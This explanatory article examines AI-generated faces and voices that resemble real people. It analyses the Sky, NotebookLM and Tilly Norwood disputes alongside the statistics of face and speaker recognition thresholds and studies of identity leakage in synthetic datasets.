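# AI-Generated Lookalikes: Faces and Voices That Resemble Real People Without Copying Them

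## What a generated lookalike is and how one comes about

A generated lookalike is a face or voice produced by a computer model that people associate with a particular real person, although it does not reproduce that person's image or recording. Many people call such a voice a soundalike. In one of the best-known examples, some users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT said in May 2024 that its voice Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, the actress who voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Fortune's *OpenAI says chatbot voice is not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson* (2024) reported that the company planned to halt the voice. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) attributes it to a different actress, who spoke in her own natural voice.

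Under this definition, a lookalike has to make people think of a real person, but they need not mistake it for that person. Sky's users knew that they were talking to software, and its voice still reminded some of them of Johansson. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) drew a stricter notion of "likeness" from court cases, in which a depiction has to identify someone well enough that viewers could wonder whether it shows that person. A lookalike may meet that standard but doesn't have to.

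A replica, by contrast, starts from a particular person's images or recordings and aims to reproduce that person. A replica of a voice is usually called a clone. For faces, Bariach and colleagues describe the usual method, in which an image model trained on enough photographs of one person can show that person in new settings and artistic styles. A face swap also copies a person, but it lays their face over an existing photograph or film, whereas a generative model rebuilds the face from what it has learned and needs no particular footage to start from.

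Lookalikes existed long before generative models. A human impersonator has their own face and voice but uses dress, manner or vocal style to call someone else to mind. In 2019, the singer Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21 over a model whose features, clothes and hairstyle allegedly recalled one of her music videos. A chance double resembles someone without trying to. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) reviews tests in which the strongest face recognition systems of the day had difficulty with lookalikes and twins. Unlike an impersonator or a chance double, a generated lookalike may have a face or voice that belongs to no living person.

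### Embeddings and similarity scores

The making and the measuring of lookalikes both lean on recognition models, the kind of software that unlocks a phone when its owner looks at it. Engineers train a face recognition model on photographs of many people, with a label for each person, and adjust it until photographs of one person lie close together and photographs of different people lie far apart. "Close" and "far" have a literal meaning here. The model turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can read as an arrow pointing in some direction. The similarity score of two photographs is usually the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

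$$\text{score}(a,b) = \cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For a collection of celebrity photographs, *Identity and Attribute Preserving Thumbnail Upscaling* (2021) reports an average angle of 51.5° between two pictures of the same celebrity, which corresponds to a score of about 0.62. The average for two pictures of different celebrities was 89.8°, a score of almost exactly 0. A system that decides whether two samples show the same person uses a recognition threshold between these scores. Some pairs of strangers will pass it, and the share that do is the false match rate.

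This training doesn't teach the model which strangers look alike. *Finding your Lookalike* (2018) pointed out that recognition models learn each identity as a separate class, and that a face can remind you of somebody you would never confuse it with. Pictures of different celebrities were at 90° to each other, give or take 4.4°, so nearly every pair of strangers scored close to zero. That leaves little room for the score to show that one stranger looks more like you than another. *PerFace* (2025) made the same criticism of scores optimised for verifying identity.

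Voices are compared in much the same way, but their scores have a further weakness. In *Speaker Generation*, Stanton, Shannon and colleagues (2021) measured voices with embeddings of 256 numbers and reported cosine distance, which is one minus the score. In one of their data sets, a synthetic copy of a speaker was typically 0.27 from that speaker's real recordings but only 0.17 from the nearest synthetic copy of somebody else. They suspected that the embedding also responded to reverberation, channel noise and traces of the synthesis. A low score between a generated voice and a real one can therefore reflect how the audio was produced as much as a difference between speakers.

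### How a model makes a person who does not exist

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from an image of random noise and remove the noise step by step, guided by what they learned from their training photographs, until a picture remains. Different starting noise produces a different face. To get many pictures of one invented person, engineers add conditioning, an extra input that steers the generator towards a particular output. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Arc2Face system does this with embeddings. It finds the main directions in which the embeddings of real faces vary, samples a new point in that space, and passes the point to a diffusion model that generates a matching face.

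The Google paper *Speaker Generation* describes a similar way to invent voices. Its speech generator learns one embedding for each speaker in the training recordings. The researchers fit a probability distribution to those embeddings (a mixture of bell curves that depends on the speaker's gender and regional accent), draw a new point from it at random, and have the generator speak in the voice that point represents. When they trained on 1,100 American voices, the typical invented voice was as far from its nearest training speaker as the typical training speaker was from its own nearest neighbour, a distance of 0.24 in both cases. This is a sign of good engineering, but it also means that inventing a voice gives no special protection against sounding like a real person.

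Some current systems can both clone a voice and invent one. *TTSonic* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a speech generator from the Chinese company ByteDance whose acoustic stage takes a speaker embedding of 192 numbers. The embedding can come from a recording, which produces a clone, or from a separate module that works from a written description of a voice, which produces a new speaker. For a clone, the system can also take in a stretch of the original audio, which carries fine detail that the 192 numbers leave out.

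*VoiceDesigner* (2026) describes a system with a mode that falls between replicating a voice and creating a new one. The user supplies a recording and an instruction, such as to make the voice darker, and the system alters the speaker's voice accordingly. A lightly edited voice is plainly a replica, but after heavy editing perhaps nobody would recognise the speaker, even though the result is still based on a real recording. The difference between a replica and a new voice then becomes a matter of degree.

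### Routes to resemblance

A generated face can resemble a real person by chance, without the generator having taken anything from that person, and recognition systems find many such resemblances. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared nine collections of synthetic faces with large sets of real photographs. Against two of those sets, practically every synthetic face had a "match", even when the generator had not been trained on the photographs. They call this phantom leakage. Comparing a face with half a million photographs gives half a million chances of a close match, and pairs of real strangers in the sets were often even more alike. Some matches may not be due to chance, however, because photo collections from the web overlap, so a person in a supposedly unseen set may also appear in the training data.

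A second explanation is the training data. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four image generators the names of 1,269 public figures and compared the results with a photograph of each. The more famous the person, the closer the generated face tended to be, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. When a model had not learned a name, it made up a plausible face from the demographic cues in the name, so "Jolie Fuster" produces someone other than Jodie Foster. When a user asks for a memorised face by name, the output is a replica, but the same stored features can also appear when the user has not asked for that person. In that case the person's photographs were part of the training data, though it is hard to establish how much of the new face they account for.

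People's photographs can also reach a generator through its conditioning, because the identity signal often comes from a recognition model trained on a different and much larger set of pictures. The synthetic collection IDiff-Face, for example, used a generator trained on 70,000 images and an identity model trained on 5.8 million. Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked nine collections for identity leakage, meaning generated faces that are closer to the real people in the data than unrelated people are to one another. In the worst collection, the leakage came mainly through the conditioning, so an audit of only the generator's own training photographs would miss it.

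A user can also describe a real person without naming them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that image generators could turn such descriptions into recognisable celebrity faces, and did so more often for more famous people. In these cases the user intends the resemblance, and the generator produces it from pictures it was trained on. A description may also produce a lookalike by accident, if its few words happen to fit one face or voice that is well represented in the training data better than the others.

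A lookalike can be a blend of several people. Suppose an engineer averages the embeddings of *n* unrelated people, which are at right angles to one another, and generates a face from the result. The average scores 1/√*n* against each contributor, or 0.71 for two people, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. Two ordinary photographs of one celebrity scored about 0.62 in the measurements above, so in theory a two-person blend is as close to each contributor as two photographs of the same person are to each other. Real scores will be lower, because generators render a point imperfectly and photographs vary. Still, the score falls with the square root of the number of people, much more slowly than each person's share of the blend, which is 1/*n*.

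Many generated faces look like unintended blends. Bariach and colleagues note that models with broad training often produce average or indistinct faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues listed the ten real photographs nearest to each synthetic face, and the most common result was six to eight different people among the ten. In most collections, one person dominated the list for fewer than 5% of faces. They interpret this as a sign that synthetic faces draw on several identities, but a face that drew on none of those people would also have photographs of several different people nearest to it.

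Finally, a company can hire an actor whose natural voice resembles somebody else's. According to OpenAI, its Sky voice is a clone of one actress's voice that listeners associate with Scarlett Johansson, so a single voice can be a replica of one person and a lookalike of another. The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports that account, reporting that the actress's own voice test sounded identical to Sky. A voice made this way contains no recording of the famous person, but if the company chose the actor for the resemblance, it has used the public's familiarity with the famous voice.

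### Three questions inside the word "resembles"

Saying that a generated voice resembles a singer may mean that a recognition model gives the pair a high score, that the voice reminds people of the singer, or that the singer's recordings helped produce it. Each claim needs its own evidence. In phantom leakage, for example, scores are high even though no copying took place. Scores and perception are related to some degree. When Stanton and colleagues asked people whether the two clips in each of 1,294 pairs came from the same speaker, the answers tracked the embedding scores. But the question was about identity, and people who judge that two clips come from different speakers may still find that one voice reminds them of the other.

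Cause is usually the hardest of the three to settle from outside. In October 2025 the dance track "I Run" spread on TikTok, and many fans thought the singer was Jorja Smith, a British artist who had no part in it. The producer, Harrison Walker, says he recorded the vocal himself and used the music generator Suno to turn it into a female voice. Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith's label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track* reports the makers' claim that they prompted for "soulful vocal samples" and made no specific reference to Smith. Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race says Jorja Smith's label* gives three possible explanations: Walker may have steered Suno towards Smith, Suno may have produced Smith's style in response to "soulful" and "female", or the likeness may be coincidence. Many posts promoting the track carried the tag #jorjasmith, which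 is evidence of how the makers used the resemblance in marketing, but the prompts and Suno's training records would be needed to establish where it came from.

Listeners and a speaker recognition model can disagree sharply about whether a synthetic voice resembles a real person's, as an invented case shows. A publisher orders two synthetic narrators for its audiobooks. For one, it types in a description of a low, dry, unhurried woman's voice. After the launch, listeners write in to say that the narrator is Ruth Calder, who presented a radio programme for twenty years. A speaker recognition model scores the narrator against Calder's broadcasts at 0.30, far below the publisher's threshold of 0.55 for a match, and an audit finds no recording of Calder in the training data.

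The other narrator, a warm tenor, prompts no letters. It scores 0.70 against the podcast of a dentist in Leeds, and the training data include eleven hours of that podcast. The dentist's patients would recognize the voice at once, but none of them has bought the audiobook. Calder therefore has a lookalike even though the generator took nothing from Calder. The generator did learn from the dentist's recordings, but the dentist has no lookalike until somebody who knows the voice hears the narration.

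## Three disputes: Sky, the NotebookLM voice and Tilly Norwood

Scarlett Johansson complained about a ChatGPT voice in 2024. In 2025 the Scottish actor Briony Monroe objected to an AI-generated film character, and in January 2026 the radio host David Greene sued over a voice in a Google product. Each said the generated version resembled them, other people agreed, and the company replied that it had not used them at all. No outsider has reported seeing the training data in any of the three disputes. The arguments therefore rest on the resemblances people noticed, the companies' accounts of their own work and, for the two voices, a few measurements.

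### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

OpenAI launched spoken conversation in ChatGPT in September 2023 with five voices, one of them Sky. According to the company's account in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match*, casting took five months and drew more than 400 submissions. OpenAI says it hired Sky's actress months before its chief executive, Sam Altman, first contacted Scarlett Johansson. Altman then asked Johansson twice to license her voice. According to Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*, Johansson says Altman thought her voice would comfort people who were wary of humanlike AI, and that she declined for personal reasons. His last approach came two days before OpenAI unveiled its new assistant on 13 May 2024. Altman posted the word "her" on X that day.

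Johansson said she was shocked at how "eerily similar" Sky sounded. OpenAI paused the voice within a week. Fortune reported that the company would not explain why it had done this if the voice belonged to somebody else. Altman said at a conference that it was not Johansson's voice and was not supposed to be. The company said he had not followed the casting closely and had left it to the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Murati told NPR that she didn't know what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing Sky to her.

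The casting records that support OpenAI's account are good evidence that it didn't clone Johansson's voice, but weaker evidence about why it chose this actress from 400 submissions. OpenAI hired the actress before Johansson refused, so the refusal can't have prompted the choice. The film *Her*, released ten years earlier, could still have influenced it, as Altman has called it his favourite movie about AI. It remains unknown whether Altman ever told the casting team to look for a voice like Johansson's.

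At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University compared Sky, as heard in OpenAI's demonstrations, with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. It used several AI models that rate how alike two voices are. Johansson's voice was more like Sky than were the voices of 98% of the other actresses. The models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as more like Sky than Johansson's.

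Two percent of 600 is 12, so about a dozen actresses were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was. Any recording would have twelve of the 600 in its top 2%, so the result carries weight only because listeners had named Johansson before anyone measured the voices. If they had named her purely because of *Her* and Altman's post, she would have had about one chance in fifty of ranking that high. The listeners were therefore hearing a real resemblance between the two voices.

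But one in fifty probably exaggerates the coincidence. Sky sounds like a fairly young American woman with a warm manner. If the 600 actresses ranged widely in age and accent, many of them were unlikely to sound like her, and Johansson would stand out less among actresses of Sky's type.

If the same figure of about 2% applies to professional actresses, and half of the 400 submissions came from women, the casting team would have had around four voices on file that sounded as much like Johansson's as Sky does, without looking for any. OpenAI could easily have picked one of them, whether by accident or on purpose.

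The Arizona State team also compared individual features of the two voices. Sky's pitch was slightly higher, and Johansson's voice was a little breathier. Sky was more expressive than Johansson was in *Her*, and far more expressive than she is in ordinary speech. The team's estimates of vocal tract length (the throat, mouth and nasal passages, whose size shapes the sound of a voice) were identical. This match is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem, because tract length roughly follows body size and many women would share the same estimate. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

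Rijul Gupta, who heads DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, ran a second analysis. He used a model trained on both real and synthetic voices, which he believes suits it to such comparisons. Gupta told IT Brew that he had found no evidence of a match and thought it very unlikely that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice. He cautioned that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows what it used.

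The two analyses are compatible. Gupta tested whether Sky and Johansson were the same speaker, while the Arizona State team ranked Johansson among other women who might sound like Sky. A voice can easily fail Gupta's test and still rank high on the team's list. Gupta's result also can't show whether OpenAI chose Sky's voice for its resemblance to Johansson's. If Sky is a clone of another woman's voice, as OpenAI says, a good speaker recognition model should find no match with Johansson either way.

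There seem to have been few public developments since June 2024. Sky is no longer available in ChatGPT, and no court has ruled on the dispute. OpenAI has not named the actress, citing her privacy and safety.

### David Greene and the NotebookLM host

NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user uploads. In September 2024 Google added Audio Overviews, which turns the documents into a podcast-style chat between two AI hosts, one male and one female. That autumn a former colleague emailed Greene, who had hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. The colleague joked about being "probably the 148th person" to ask. Greene had never heard of NotebookLM.

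The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* reports that when Greene tried NotebookLM, he heard his own cadence and intonation in the male host, along with the "uhhs" and "likes" he had worked for years to cut down but never quite eliminated. His wife's eyes popped when he played it to her. Friends, relatives and co-workers wrote to ask if the voice was his. Mike Pesca, a podcaster who once worked with Greene at NPR and whose hobby is identifying the celebrities behind television commercials, immediately thought the voice was Greene's and assumed that Google had paid him. A reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, wrote in October 2024 that one host sounded "eerily like" Greene.

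This is better evidence than it may look, because many of these people knew Greene's voice well and nothing prompted them to think of him. People who heard Johansson in Sky had been prompted by a famous film and a post by OpenAI's chief executive. But people who heard no resemblance had no reason to email Greene, so nobody knows how many of them there were. Others online thought the host sounded like other people, including the former tech podcaster Leo Laporte and the hosts of the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. Greene's *Complaint* (2026) lists a review by the travel-industry site WIT among those that compared the host to Greene, but the passage it quotes never names him. The reviewer heard "the flow and cadence of your typical NPR explainer", with "uhms" and "aahs", which describes a genre that many people besides Greene work in.

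Greene filed the complaint in a California state court on 23 January 2026. He alleges that Google trained its voice model on his recordings, and that Google, by whatever technical means, deliberately made the host sound so much like him that ordinary listeners mistook it for him. Google spokesperson José Castañeda called the allegations baseless and said the sound of the male voice "is based on a paid professional actor Google hired."

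Google moved the case to federal court in March, arguing that it was really about copyright, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California returned it to state court in July (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reported in late October that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if everything in the complaint were true. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't settle any facts. No court has yet decided where the voice came from or whether listeners take it for Greene's.

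Greene infers from the podcasts that his voice was in the training data because, according to the complaint, his voice and mannerisms could not otherwise appear in them. That doesn't follow, since a hired actor may naturally sound like him, as Sky's actress apparently sounded like Johansson, or a voice may resemble his by chance.

Google's denial also has a gap, because Castañeda's statement covers only the sound of the voice. The hosts hesitate, banter and interrupt themselves, and a speech model could have learned those habits from other people's recordings while taking its timbre (the quality that distinguishes one voice from another) from the actor. So Google may have hired an actor, as it says, and Greene's broadcasts may still have been among many that shaped the delivery. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, has raised a possibility more favourable to Google,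 that the tool learned from a large data set a typical anchor's tone and delivery, which Greene happens to share.

### What a score of 53 to 60% means

Greene also hired a forensic software company, which the complaint doesn't name. The company ran four speaker recognition models on recordings of Greene and the NotebookLM host, which gave scores of 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61. From these scores, it reported 53 to 60% confidence, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice. The company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

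The percent sign is misleading. The company's scale runs from −100% to 100%, and a probability can't be negative. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so the "confidence" is almost certainly that score multiplied by 100. A result of 60% means that the two embeddings point in directions about 53° apart, not that there is a 60% chance the voice is Greene's, let alone that Google trained on it.

How close that is depends on the scores for other pairs of voices. The company also compared the host with a few other NPR presenters, and the highest score was 0.35, for an episode presented by A Martínez. A second Martínez episode scored 0.28. The company also compared Greene with Martínez, who are two different real people, and got 0.34 for one episode and 0.24 for the other.

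These comparisons are the most useful part of the exhibit. They show that two different NPR hosts can score about 0.35 against each other and that changing the episode can move a score by 0.1. Greene's lowest score against the NotebookLM host is still 0.18 above the highest control score. The comparisons also weaken the simplest form of Eisgrau's suggestion, since a generic public-radio voice should be about as close to Greene's colleagues as it is to Greene. The Inquirer's explanation that a score above zero means the voices are similar is too generous, because by that standard Martínez sounds like both the NotebookLM host and Greene.

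The control group was tiny, however. Comparing Greene with a few colleagues can show that his voice is closer to the host's than theirs are, but not how rare a score of 0.53 is. If one American man in a thousand would score that high against the host, the resemblance would be much rarer than Johansson's to Sky, but about five men among 5,000 male broadcasters and podcasters would still reach it. Scoring the other men whom listeners named, Laporte and Dax Shepard of *Armchair Expert*, would be an obvious check, but neither is among the controls.

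The company also applied a single 50% threshold to four models. Engineers set the recognition threshold for each model separately, and a score of 0.53 could be a clear match in one model and fall just short of a match in another. Stanton and colleagues suspected that traces of synthesis can lower a score, so Greene's scores may also understate the likeness.

None of this shows whether Google trained on Greene's recordings. An actor who happened to sound exactly like Greene could get a perfect score, just as a clone could. A low score wouldn't clear Google either, because a company can train on a person's recordings and still produce a voice that sounds nothing like that person.

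Google could do much more to settle where the timbre came from by having someone run the same models on its hired actor's recordings. If the actor scored 0.9 against the host and Greene scored 0.6, Google's account would look very strong. If the actor scored no higher than Greene, Google would have a lot to explain. The case is going ahead, so Greene's lawyers will presumably ask for those recordings.

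### Tilly Norwood and Briony Monroe

Tilly Norwood is a photorealistic computer-generated "actress" made by Particle6, a London studio that the Dutch actor and producer Eline van der Velden founded in 2015. The character caused an uproar in Hollywood in the autumn of 2025, when talent agents were said to be interested in signing it. The actors Emily Blunt and Whoopi Goldberg objected publicly. Goldberg complained that human performers would be competing with something generated from thousands of other actors.

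Monroe, then 28, learned of the character from an industry colleague who had seen one of the launch pictures. STV News' *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress* describes it as a medieval-themed picture on the character's Instagram page. Monroe said she had to sit down when she saw it. She told the journalist Bradley, whose report the agency Talker distributed, that many people had contacted her to ask whether the character was based on her. She also believed that one scene in the character's showreel copied her mannerisms.

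Monroe acknowledged that the other pictures of Tilly don't look like her and that the face changes from clip to clip. Social media users saw the likeness, but some also saw Florence Pugh, and one called the character a combination of the two.

Xicoia, the AI talent studio behind the character's launch, denied using Monroe's likeness, image, voice or personal data "in any way" and said it had developed Tilly "entirely from scratch". Particle6 maintains that any likeness is a coincidence. Equity, the British performers' union, approached the producer on Monroe's behalf and took legal advice. Its public complaint is mainly about transparency, because a performer who suspects that a studio has used their face has no way to find out.

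Nobody has published a measurement of the likeness, and a single striking picture is weak evidence. If one young actress in 200 strikingly resembled any given generated face, about five in a group of a thousand could have had Monroe's experience with that one picture, and the studio has released many pictures in which the face varies. A face recognition model could score the medieval picture against photographs of Monroe, Pugh and several hundred other actresses, much as the Arizona State team did for Sky. That would show whether Monroe's resemblance is unusual, but not where the face came from.

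Monroe also claimed, more broadly, that the makers will have used many actresses' faces, most of them probably without consent. The studio's denial may not answer this claim, which is about training data in general. If the studio used a generator that another company had trained, it could truthfully say that it never put in a picture of Monroe and still not know whether her films were in the training footage.

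Monroe's complaint has led to no public finding, and the character's maker has since cast it in a full-length film, *Misaligned*, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in July in *Controversial AI ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood lands her first starring role*. Van der Velden defended the project after further criticism, and BNN Bloomberg's *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026) quotes her as saying that Tilly "was made to be a talking point". On its *Tilly Norwood* website, Particle6 now presents the character as an awareness project and calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure, which is close to what Equity wants. British performers are still pressing for such rules, and on 30 November 2026 The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* named Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman among the actors demanding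 urgent action on deepfakes.

### Delivery, mannerism and the things people measured

Greene and Monroe both pointed to behaviour as well as to a voice or a face. Greene's impression rested heavily on speech habits, such as how often the voice says "like". The forensic company's models weren't built to pick up much of this, because a speaker embedding should come out the same whatever a person is saying. The scores therefore support his claim about how the voice sounds but provide little evidence about its speech habits.

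Someone could easily test the rest by counting the fillers per minute in Greene's broadcasts, NotebookLM's output and a few dozen other podcasts, and comparing their pauses and pitch movements. The other podcasts matter most because the WIT reviewer heard the same "uhms" and took them for standard public-radio style. If most hosts talk that way, Greene's fillers help explain why his friends thought of him but are weak evidence of whose recordings Google used.

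Only the Sky analysis measured delivery. Sky was far more expressive than Johansson is in ordinary speech, and closer to her performance in *Her*, so people who thought of Johansson may have been remembering the film's assistant more than the actress. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Users had been able to choose Sky for eight months when OpenAI demonstrated a model that could add emotion to its speech. Many viewers found the new assistant oddly flirtatious, and the dispute broke out within days. But Altman posted "her" on the day of the demonstration, so nobody can separate the effect of the new delivery from the effect of his hint.

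There is no measurement of how closely Norwood's face or movement resembles Monroe's. A score computed from still pictures would miss a mannerism, so someone would have to compare the showreel scene with footage of Monroe and of other actors playing similar scenes. A match would suggest copying only if the mannerism is rare enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. In her interviews with Bradley and STV News, Monroe doesn't say which mannerism she means.

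## Recognition thresholds and the real people behind synthetic faces

The forensic company in the NotebookLM dispute applied a single recognition threshold to four different models. Engineers normally decide how often they can accept a false match, then find the score that gives that rate in the model they are using. That threshold depends on the model, the test photographs and the system's purpose, so it can't mark the boundary between one person's face and another's.

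### How engineers set a threshold

Two pictures of one person are a mated pair, and two pictures of different people are a non-mated pair. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) defines a false match as accepting a non-mated pair as one person, and a false non-match as rejecting a mated pair. To set a threshold, engineers score many non-mated pairs for similarity and choose a value that only the permitted share exceeds. With 10,000 non-mated pairs and a false match rate of 0.1%, ten pairs may pass, so the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. It therefore depends on the ten highest-scoring pairs, and a different set of 10,000 would give a somewhat different threshold.

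Borsukiewicz and colleagues took their non-mated pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs from the web. They chose a false match rate of 0.1%, the operational minimum in the European border agency Frontex's guidelines for automated border control. For EdgeFace, a recognition model designed for phones and other small devices, this gave a threshold of 0.2316. Merino and colleagues used a version of ArcFace, one of the most common recognition models, at a stricter rate of 1 in 10,000 and got a threshold of 0.356. These thresholds correspond to angles of about 77° and 69°. Two pictures that scored 0.30 in both models would count as one person in the first setting and two people in the second, even though both systems would be working as intended.

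Raising a threshold reduces false matches but adds false non-matches, so the right setting depends on which mistake does more harm. A phone needs a low false match rate, even if its owner sometimes has to try twice. A higher rate is acceptable in an app that sorts holiday photographs, where putting a picture in the wrong album does little harm.

The rate also holds only for pairs and pictures like those in the test set. Merino and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of strangers with high ArcFace scores, then shrank one picture in each pair. At a threshold of 0.356, with 30 pixels between the pupils in the smaller picture, the system accepted 2 of 32 pairs of strangers, against the nominal 1 in 10,000. At the same threshold and the lowest resolution, 5 pixels between the pupils, it accepted 21 of 32 pairs of strangers but only 6 of 32 pairs showing the same person. These are small samples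 of deliberately hard cases.

Lookalikes also cause false matches in sharp pictures. In *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022) found that a state-of-the-art system gave lookalike pairs very high similarity scores, which significantly raised its false match rate. They then trained a classifier on the differences between the two embeddings, instead of reducing them to a single angle. It separated lookalike pairs from genuine pairs, wrongly classifying about 2.7% of each. So the embeddings of two lookalikes can contain good evidence that they are different people, much of which is lost in the similarity score.

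### How many strangers match one face

A low false match rate sounds reassuring until someone compares a face with a whole population. Suppose the rate is 0.1%. A face then has a probability of 0.999 of not matching a given stranger, and if the comparisons are independent, a probability of 0.999 multiplied by itself *N* times of matching none of *N* strangers. The chance of at least one match is whatever remains. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) uses this standard formula:

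$$P_N = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

At a false match rate of 0.1%, a generated face unrelated to anyone in a town of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of matching at least one resident, and on average it will match five.

| False match rate | People needed for an even chance of a match | Chance of a match among 5,000 people | Average matches among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 99.3% | 8 million |
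| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 39% | 800,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 4.9% | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 690,000 | 0.5% | 8,000 |

Even at a false match rate of one in a million, which is far stricter than the settings above, a random face matches about 8,000 living people. Practically any synthetic face therefore matches a real person, so a claim that one does is uninformative unless it includes how many people the search covered.

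Tests on real photographs show the same growth. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews experiments with collections of 1,000 to 64,000 people. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the collection's size. As the collections grew, the scores of the most similar strangers rose, while the scores of genuine pairs hardly changed.

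This problem also affects police searches. Merino and colleagues describe the case of a man named Williams, the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face recognition match. Michigan's system compared a poor surveillance image of a thief with about 49 million pictures. A threshold that falsely matches one picture in a million would let through about 49 strangers' pictures in a search of that size. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates, and an expired driving licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also in the collection, but neither list included it. On the list with the expired photograph, more than 230 other pictures therefore ranked between two photographs of the same man, which gives some idea of how much a score depends on the photograph.

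*Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* gives a sense of how alike people who pass such a threshold are. It measured how similar identical twins look to a network, then searched a collection of 15,455 unrelated people for pairs at least that similar. It found that 39.8% of the people had at least one stranger who was as close to them as the average twin is to the other. At a stricter setting, taken from the most similar quarter of the twins, 1.475% did. By the formula, these shares correspond to rates of about 1 in 30,000 and one in a million per pair of strangers. To that network, a one-in-a-million stranger is about as similar as the more alike pairs of identical twins. The study cautions that the collection was too small to estimate how common lookalikes are in general, and a network measures similarity differently from how a person judges it.

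The formula rests on two assumptions, that every pair of strangers has the same chance of matching and that the comparisons are independent. Both fail for faces. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* points out that false matches are more common between people of the same demographic group. For a face from group *x*, the calculation therefore needs a separate rate for each group *g* in the population, weighted by the number of people in it:

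$$P = 1-\prod_g (1-\text{FMR}_{x,g})^{N_g}$$

Faces from groups that make up much of a collection get more false matches because the collection contains more people who resemble them. Suppose half of all faces resemble many others and have a false match rate of 0.19%, while the other half are unusual and have a rate of 0.01%. The average is still 0.1%. In a collection of 5,000 people, a face from the first half is practically certain to match someone, but an unusual one has only a 39% chance. Across all faces, the chance of a match is about 70%, well below the 99.3% in the table.

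The average number of matches is the same whether or not the comparisons are independent, because averages add up either way. At a match rate of one in a million, a face still has about 8,000 matches in the world on average, but some faces will have tens of thousands and others none. Bariach and colleagues noted that many generators lean towards average-looking faces. Such faces probably lie in the crowded regions of face space, and so have more real doubles than a typical living person.

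### The search for leaked identities

Chance can explain why a synthetic face matches somebody, but the face may still have a closer link to the people in the generator's training data. Developers have a practical reason to look for such a link. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) reports that recognition models learn from huge collections of photographs that researchers took from the web without consent, and that the owners of many prominent collections have withdrawn them. The review found 25 synthetic replacements built between 2018 and 2025. These offer little privacy if their faces reproduce the people in the original photographs, and the review put preventing this identity leakage first among its seven requirements.

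*This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, 2021) reports an early test of whether a face generator leaks the identities of people in its training data. The test used StyleGAN2, an older, adversarial type of generator in which one network produces faces while another tries to tell them from real photographs. StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits, each of a different person. The researchers used five recognition models to score the similarity of 28,547 pairs of real portraits and 57,094 pairs that each combined a real portrait with a generated one. They reasoned that if identities were leaking, generated faces should on average be more similar to real faces than real faces are to one another.

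Two of the five models, ArcFace and SphereFace, showed that pattern. Two others showed the reverse, and the fifth, the most accurate, showed almost no difference. With ArcFace, at a threshold that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of real strangers, a real face was 6.6 times as likely to match a generated face by mistake. Tinsley and colleagues concluded that people in the training data run a higher risk of false matches than people outside it.

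But every real portrait in Tinsley and colleagues' comparison came from FFHQ, StyleGAN2's training set, so the ratio may apply just as much to people the generator had never processed. This is plausible because they set the generator halfway between maximum variety and the average face. That setting improves the pictures but pulls every generated face towards the average, which would make the faces more similar than usual to everybody.

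Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same generator and the same portraits. They compared 11,000 synthetic faces with all of FFHQ and used a separate collection of real people to estimate how many lookalikes a normal population contains. At first the synthetic faces had more lookalikes than that estimate. The closest pairs were children, whom recognition models handle badly because their training data contain few of them. Rejecting any new face that was too close to an earlier one removed most of the children and eliminated the excess. Many of the closest remaining pairs appeared to be East Asian, which the researchers thought might reflect another weakness of the recognition model.

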